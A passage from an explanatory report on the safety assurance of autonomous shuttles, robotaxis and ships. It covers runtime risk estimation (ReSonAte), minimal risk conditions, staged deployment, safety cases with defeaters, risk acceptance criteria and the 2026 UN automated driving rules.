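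*ReSonAte* (Hartsell, Ramakrishna and colleagues, 2021) tested a monitor of this kind in a simulated car, after training it on 6,000 images of clear and rainy scenes. When the researchers made the images unusually bright, the monitor scored 98% on a measure that combines missed detections and false alarms. But they had chosen brightness themselves, so the score doesn't show how well the monitor would detect a condition nobody had thought of.

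Such a monitor also responds to how unfamiliar a scene looks, so it can miss a familiar-looking scene with an unfamiliar meaning. A flooded street might look strange enough to trigger it, but the hospital porter with a raised hand probably wouldn't, because the camera has often recorded people standing at crossings.

The monitor can also raise false alarms. The EU parking rules allow for one kind. If a brief positioning error makes a car appear to have left its domain, the car can continue once it confirms that it is still inside.

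### Estimating risk during the journey

Detecting the boundary gives a yes-or-no answer, but conditions often get worse gradually. ReSonAte, which Hartsell and colleagues developed at Vanderbilt University, continuously estimates how likely a collision is in the current conditions. It starts from a bow-tie diagram that engineers draw during design. Threats, such as a pedestrian crossing the road, are on the left. The "top event", when the system loses control of the hazard, is in the middle, and the consequences are on the right. Barriers between them can stop one from leading to the next.

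For the simulated car, the threats were pedestrians and other vehicles in its way. The neural network that drove the car was the barrier against both. If it failed, the car approached the obstacle too fast, which was the top event, and emergency braking based on radar was the last barrier before a collision. The estimate is then

*collision rate = (pedestrian rate × P₁ + vehicle rate × P₂) × P₃*

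P₁ and P₂ are the probabilities that the network fails to slow down for a pedestrian or a vehicle, and P₃ is the probability that emergency braking fails. Any of these terms can change with the weather, with faults in the car and with the output of its monitors. Invented figures for the shuttle show the effect:

| | Clear day | Heavy rain and a blurred camera |
|---|---|---|
| Pedestrians and vehicles in the way | 30 an hour | 30 an hour |
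| Driving software fails to slow down | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 50 |
| Emergency braking fails | 1 in 100 | 1 in 10 |
| Estimated collision rate | Once in 3,300 hours | Once in 17 hours |

Neither barrier has stopped working completely, but the risk is 200 times higher because both have become weaker.

Hartsell and colleagues estimated the failure probabilities by simulating one threat at a time, with 300 runs for vehicles in the car's path. If the network failed k times in n scenes with a particular fault, they estimated the probability of failure as (k + 1)/(n + 2). Five failures in 58 scenes with a blurred camera would give 6/60, or 10%. The added numbers prevent a short run of successes from producing an estimate of zero. The researchers measured the effect of each fault separately and combined the results, assuming the faults act independently. This requires far less data than testing every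 combination, since blur and blockage on three cameras can combine in 64 ways, but it underestimates the risk of any combination that is worse than the separate effects suggest.

They tested the estimates on 608 simulated scenes, in which the car had an average of 0.83 collisions a minute. The changing estimates fitted the results better than a constant rate, even though they had calculated the constant rate afterwards from the same results. The log-likelihood was 30.9 higher under the changing estimates, which means the observed collisions were about 5% more likely per scene on average, and about 26 trillion times as likely over all 608 scenes. Estimates above one collision a minute tended to be too high.

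These results support using ReSonAte to recognise when conditions have become more dangerous. They provide little evidence about its accuracy for a car that crashes once in millions of kilometres, and Hartsell and colleagues acknowledge that random simulation would rarely produce the failures of a more refined system. The formula also assumes that the barriers fail independently, and its estimate leaves out any threat missing from the diagram, however dangerous.

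Calculating the risk takes only 0.3 milliseconds, but the monitors that supply the data lengthened the car's processing cycle from 0.024 to 0.217 seconds. At 50 km/h, a car travels 2.7 metres in the added time, so the monitoring can delay braking unless the designers run it separately or on a faster computer.

### Where to stop

When the estimated risk passes a threshold, the machine needs a safer action to switch to. For a road vehicle, this usually means reaching a minimal risk condition, such as standing at the kerb with its hazard lights on. Stopping is useful because the vehicle doesn't have to identify the hazard first. A shuttle that can't interpret the scene ahead can stop whether the cause is a flood, a procession or a hazard nobody has listed.

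A stationary vehicle can also cause a crash or block an ambulance, so whether stopping helps depends on where the vehicle stops and how often it stops needlessly. In 10,000 trips, the hypothetical monitor described earlier stopped the shuttle correctly 95 times and needlessly 198 times, and missed five exits from the operational design domain. Suppose that continuing to drive outside the domain leads to a collision one time in 1,000.

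| Collisions in 10,000 trips | Stops at a quiet kerb | Stops in a fast lane |
|---|---|---|
| Risk of each stop | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| With the monitor | 0.03 | 0.30 |
| Without the monitor | 0.10 | 0.10 |

The monitor prevents about two-thirds of collisions at the kerb but triples the number in the fast lane, mainly because of its false alarms.

Designers can have the vehicle slow down first, or look for a better place before it stops. According to GlobalAutoRegs, a database of vehicle regulations, a mandatory Chinese standard published in July 2026 requires Level 3 systems to be able to change lanes during this manoeuvre. It applies to new types of vehicle from July 2027. But after a collision, staying put is often safer. The Cruise robotaxi in San Francisco dragged a woman along the road while it looked for a better place to stop. The EU parking rules require a car that recognises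 it has been damaged to go directly to its minimal risk condition, which it can leave only when a person drives it.

Regulators may learn little about automated vehicles that stop in unsafe places. The draft UN rules required manufacturers to report cases in which a vehicle failed to reach a minimal risk condition when it needed one. In April 2026, SAE pointed out that the rules did not require a report if the vehicle reached this condition in an unsafe place (GlobalAutoRegs, *ADS*, 2026). The draft also did not define an unsafe place. A manufacturer might therefore not have to report a robotaxi that stopped across the entrance to a fire station.

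### Widening in stages

Operators can limit the harm from unknown hazards by starting with a few vehicles in an easy domain and adding more as evidence builds up. After T kilometres without a collision, the zero-failure rule puts the collision rate below 3/T. If operators drive another D kilometres before the next review, they should therefore expect fewer than 3D/T collisions, which gives them a rough idea of how quickly they can expand.

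Doubling the total distance at each stage therefore allows for up to three collisions per stage. To keep that number below 0.3, the operator can add only 10% each time. Growing from 100,000 km to 10 million km takes seven stages with doubling and 49 with steps of 10%. The bound overstates the risk of a good system, and an operator can move faster by also counting hazardous behaviour that hurt nobody. But the bound applies only if the new kilometres resemble the old ones.

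It is therefore better to widen the domain and the machine's authority separately. In the earlier calculation, removing the attendant and moving the shuttle to a busy shopping street together raised the collision rate a hundredfold. An operator who made both changes at once would find it hard to tell which one caused a collision. If the attendant stayed on board for the first month in the shopping street, the operator could discover new hazards while somebody can still brake.

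Going slowly can also make people less safe. If the shuttle is already safer than the minibus it replaces, every month of delay means more injuries.

### Keeping or restoring a human role

Keeping a person involved addresses the transfer of decisions, and can also help in situations that designers did not list but a person would recognise. People are poor at watching a machine that rarely fails, so they are more useful when they are given a specific decision and enough time to make it. For example, a shuttle waiting at the kerb could prompt a person to decide whether a flooded road is passable. Koopman similarly proposes that a robotaxi wait for human advice after any collision. Both approaches require a safe place to wait and enough staff to respond.

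The person who stops a vehicle does not have to work for its operator. Tests under the EU parking rules have to show that someone outside the car can override or deactivate the system. On public roads, a similar control could let a police officer or ambulance driver stop a shuttle without waiting on the phone. It could also let a prankster stop one on a level crossing, so the operator would have to control who can use it.

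### A safety case that includes its own doubts

People who write a safety case usually want the system to go into service, and they may look mainly for evidence that it is safe. After a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire and exploded over Afghanistan in 2006, killing 14 people, Charles Haddon-Cave's official review found that the people who wrote the Nimrod's safety case had assumed the aircraft was safe anyway.

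Engineers can counter this by writing possible objections into the case. They call them defeaters, meaning reasons why a claim might be false or its evidence inadequate. *Safe AI* (2022) describes a method called eliminative induction, in which engineers identify such doubts and then try to remove each one or show that it is irrelevant. Confidence grows as they eliminate doubts, not as they collect more evidence of the same kind. For the claim that the shuttle stops for pedestrians on the hospital route, the record might look like this:

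| Doubt | Response | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The test images show few people pushing large objects | Tests with trolleys, beds and prams | Removed |
| Testing took place mostly in good weather | Comparison with ten years of weather records | Removed |
| The cameras may get worse with age | A monthly test against a fixed target | Reduced |
| People on the route may give orders that the software doesn't recognise | None yet | Open |

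Two of the four doubts are gone, but this doesn't make the claim 50% likely, because the open doubt could matter more than the rest. The engineers can still act on that doubt, for example by keeping an attendant on board during ambulance hours, or by letting the safety case expire after six months unless somebody resolves it.

*Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) also suggests developing a counter-case, an argument that tries to refute the claim. A separate team could argue that the shuttle is unsafe, and one convincing scenario would be enough to succeed. This gives the team a reason to look for the porter that the people who wrote the original case lack. Developing a counter-case takes experts' time, and if its writers know only the same documents, they may miss the same things.

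*Effective and reflective assurance for AI-based autonomy* (Burton, Zou and Shahbeigi Roudposhti, 2025) analyses what causes uncertainty in safety arguments for AI-based systems and identifies extensions to conventional methods that may reduce the resulting gaps. Engineers can account for such uncertainty by, for example, lowering a test result to allow for doubts about the test.

A calculation for the shuttle, with invented figures, shows why such an adjustment can matter more than extra data. The classifier detects 9,950 of 10,000 pedestrians in a test, and the target is 99%. The statistical margin is small, so the lower 95% bound is 99.4% and the shuttle passes. Then somebody notices that the test included nobody pushing a large object. On the hospital route, 2% of pedestrians do this, and a small trial suggests that the classifier detects only 70% of them. The expected detection rate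 is

*0.98 × 99.5% + 0.02 × 70% = 98.9%*

which is below the target. Another 100,000 images of the original kind would have narrowed the margin around 99.5% without correcting the mistake.

Somebody had to notice the missing trolleys before anyone could make this adjustment. The size of an adjustment can also be largely a matter of judgement, and *Safety Case Templates* describes the "calculus of confidence" as very much a research topic. *Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance Using Causal Risk Analysis* (2025) tries to make the judgement more systematic by turning fault trees into a network of probabilities that includes data suitability, model robustness and test coverage. The network is easier to inspect than a single expert's opinion, but it still depends on the numbers experts put in.

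### Causal world models

A monitor or a safety case can be wrong if it relies on a correlation. Suppose the shuttle slows down in fog, and its classifier also misses more pedestrians in those conditions. The logs will show more missed pedestrians at low speed. Someone using a purely statistical model might conclude that driving faster would improve detection. A causal model avoids this error by including fog as a cause of both the lower speed and the missed pedestrians.

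*Structural Causal World Models for Safety Assurance of AI-based Autonomy* (Zou, Stefanakos and Shahbeigi Roudposhti, 2026) proposes a formal model of this kind. The model combines rules, probabilities and causes to describe when a system can operate safely, in a form that people and software can check. Engineers could use one model to find hazards, derive requirements and monitor the system in use. These tasks now often rely on separate descriptions, which can become inconsistent. For the shuttle, such a model might link rain to droplets on the lens, droplets to a shorter detection distance, and that distance to a lower safe speed.

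Zou and colleagues see the model as a way to close the semantic gap in safety requirements. So far they have used driving examples to illustrate how it supports hazard analysis and the derivation of requirements. These examples show how engineers could apply the method, but not whether it prevents accidents or finds hazards that other methods miss. A causal model can also contain a wrong arrow or omit a variable. If nobody includes porters who direct traffic, they will be missing from the model just as they would be from an ordinary list, though a reviewer may spot the omission more easily because the model's assumptions are explicit.

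### How much risk is acceptable?

Whatever measures engineers take, some risk remains, and somebody has to decide whether it is low enough. Three criteria are common:

- **As low as reasonably practicable (ALARP)** comes from British safety law. The people responsible must keep reducing a risk until the cost of further reduction would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit.
- **At least as good as before** comes from French railways, where a new system must offer overall safety no worse than that of a comparable existing one.
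- **Positive risk balance** became prominent through the German government's ethics commission on automated driving, which in 2017 called for automated vehicles to cause less harm overall than human drivers.

The criteria can give different answers about the same shuttle. Suppose it now hits someone once in 4 million km without an attendant, compared with once in 2 million km for the minibus it replaces. It meets both comparative criteria, but under ALARP the operator still has to consider further measures. Each shuttle drives about 87,600 km a year. An attendant who prevents nine collisions in ten and costs £80,000 a year would cost about £4 million per collision avoided, which a regulator might consider disproportionate. Better sensor cleaning, at £500 a year, might prevent one collision in ten. The operator would find this much harder to refuse, because it would cost about £230,000 per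 collision avoided.

Comparing total injuries can also hide a shift in who gets hurt. If injuries to passengers fell from 8 to 2 while injuries to pedestrians rose from 4 to 6, the total would fall from 12 to 8. The shuttle would pass both comparisons, but pedestrians would be worse off even though they aren't the ones riding it.

Each criterion is harder to apply to unknown hazards. An ALARP analysis weighs specific measures, most of which target identified hazards, though a lower speed also reduces the risk from many unidentified ones. The comparative criteria count harm from any cause, but only after it has happened, so a claim at launch that the shuttle is safer than human drivers is a forecast. To show with 95% confidence that the shuttle is no worse than the minibus, a fleet of 20 would have to drive 6 million km without a collision, which would take almost three and a half years.

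The new UN rules use a competent and careful human driver as a benchmark, which is stricter than using the average driver. But nobody keeps crash statistics for careful drivers alone. A clarification proposed in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* would leave manufacturers to explain how they apply the comparison, without presuming that any one approach is better. Two companies could then meet the same standard while defining the competent and careful driver differently.

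### Learning from vehicles in service

Since nobody can find every hazard before launch, keeping risk acceptable depends largely on how people respond to the first surprise. Suppose an attendant reports that the shuttle ignored the porter's raised hand. The engineers can add the gesture to their scenarios and train the software to stop for it. The company's managers should ask why nobody spoke to the hospital's staff before the launch, because the same oversight could affect the next route. A regulator that receives the report can warn other operators, whose shuttles may have the same weakness.

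Speed matters at each of these levels, and more so as a fleet grows. If a fault causes one dangerous event per million miles, a fleet that drives 2 million miles a week will have eight events during a four-week repair. A fleet ten times as large will have 80 unless the company works faster. Somebody also has to check that the repair worked, as the repeated school-bus incidents after Waymo's recall showed.

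The UN rules make this cycle a condition of approval. Manufacturers must run a safety management system that auditors can examine, fit equipment that records safety-relevant data, and report critical and significant events. Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA Adopts Draft Global Regulation on Automated Driving Systems* (2026) describes this reporting as creating a regulatory feedback loop. At a UN meeting in March 2026, Japan's co-chair of the drafting group said the rules rely more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring in service than on strict pass-or-fail tests, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026).

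That is a sensible choice for an open context, since a fixed list of tests would have the same gaps as any other list. It also makes the result depend heavily on the skill of the assessors. They check whether the manufacturer's scenarios cover reasonably foreseeable conditions (Inside Global Tech, *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems*, 2026). Conditions that nobody could reasonably foresee are left to the monitoring.

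### Where the rules stood in December 2026

The global rules are not yet fully in force. The United Nations (2026) formally notified member countries of the draft UN Regulation, the binding part of the package, on 30 July and gave them six months to object. Unless more than a fifth of them object, the regulation will take effect around the end of January 2027. Individual countries can still decline to apply it. After the June vote, UN News and Connected Automated Driving both expected the rules to take effect in about a month, but the treaty procedure for the regulation takes longer.

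Countries that apply the regulation recognise one another's approvals. A parallel Global Technical Regulation covers a wider group that includes the United States, China and Canada, but it serves only as a template for national laws. According to Inside Global Tech, the United States had no federal safety rule in force for automated driving systems in May 2026. Negotiators already plan at least two rounds of amendments, with the last drafts due by January 2029 (GlobalAutoRegs). *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* (2026), from the international motoring federation FIA, describes the rules as the beginning of an evolving framework rather than a definitive validation of the technology.

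The European Union has allowed driverless vehicles for specific uses since 2022, but it limits each type to 1,500 registrations a year. In March 2026 the Commission began to lift this limit, starting only with automated valet parking. For robotaxis, the limit works as a form of staged deployment because it restricts how many cars can share a new fault. The limit is crude because a maker could still register 7,500 cars of one type in five years, and because a safe design faces the same limit as a poor one. Seven member states, including Austria, the Netherlands and Spain, have asked the Commission for harmonised rules on autonomous vehicles, according to 24 Orë's *Shtatë vende të BE-së kërkojnë rregulla të përbashkëta për automjetet autonome*.

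### Do the measures work at sea?

Autonomous ships are a useful test of how well these measures work beyond roads. Limiting where and when a system operates also works well for ships. An operator can restrict a crewless ferry to one crossing and keep it in port when the forecast is bad. On a longer voyage, the weather may change before the ship reaches shelter, but the operator will often have hours of warning, compared with seconds for a car.

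Stopping is much harder for a ship, because wind and current continue to move it after its engine stops. A cargo ship drifting at 1.5 knots towards rocks six nautical miles away has four hours before it runs aground, which may be enough for a tug to arrive. In a channel with rocks 0.2 nautical miles away, it has eight minutes. Its minimal risk condition might be to anchor in shallow water, hold its position with thrusters or continue slowly to open sea. The right choice changes during the voyage, so designers can't specify a single one as they might for a parking car.

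Run-time risk estimation has had only a preliminary trial in this sector. Hartsell and colleagues applied ReSonAte to a simulated underwater vehicle that followed a pipeline around fixed obstacles. When one thruster dropped to 60% efficiency, the estimated likelihood of a collision rose to 0.25. After the vehicle redistributed work among its thrusters, the estimate fell to 0.15. These changes were in the expected direction, but the researchers were still checking the estimates against larger numbers of simulated runs. The trial also had no moving obstacles, such as other ships. The vehicle's simple emergency response was to surface, which could be dangerous under a busy shipping lane.

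A ship's control centre on shore usually has more time to help than a robotaxi's remote assistant. But a crew on board also repairs pumps, puts out fires and notices strange smells, which nobody on shore can do. Removing the crew leaves fewer people on board to be hurt, so the same accident may cause less harm to people even if it becomes more likely.

Staged deployment and monitoring lose the most effectiveness when applied to ships, because so few ships are similar. Suppose conventional ships of a certain type have a serious collision or grounding once in 100 years of service. Ten autonomous ships would need to operate for 30 years without such an accident to show that they do no worse. Their operators would have to rely much more on analysis, simulation and near misses, and on sharing incident reports with competitors whose ships may have different engines, sensors and software.
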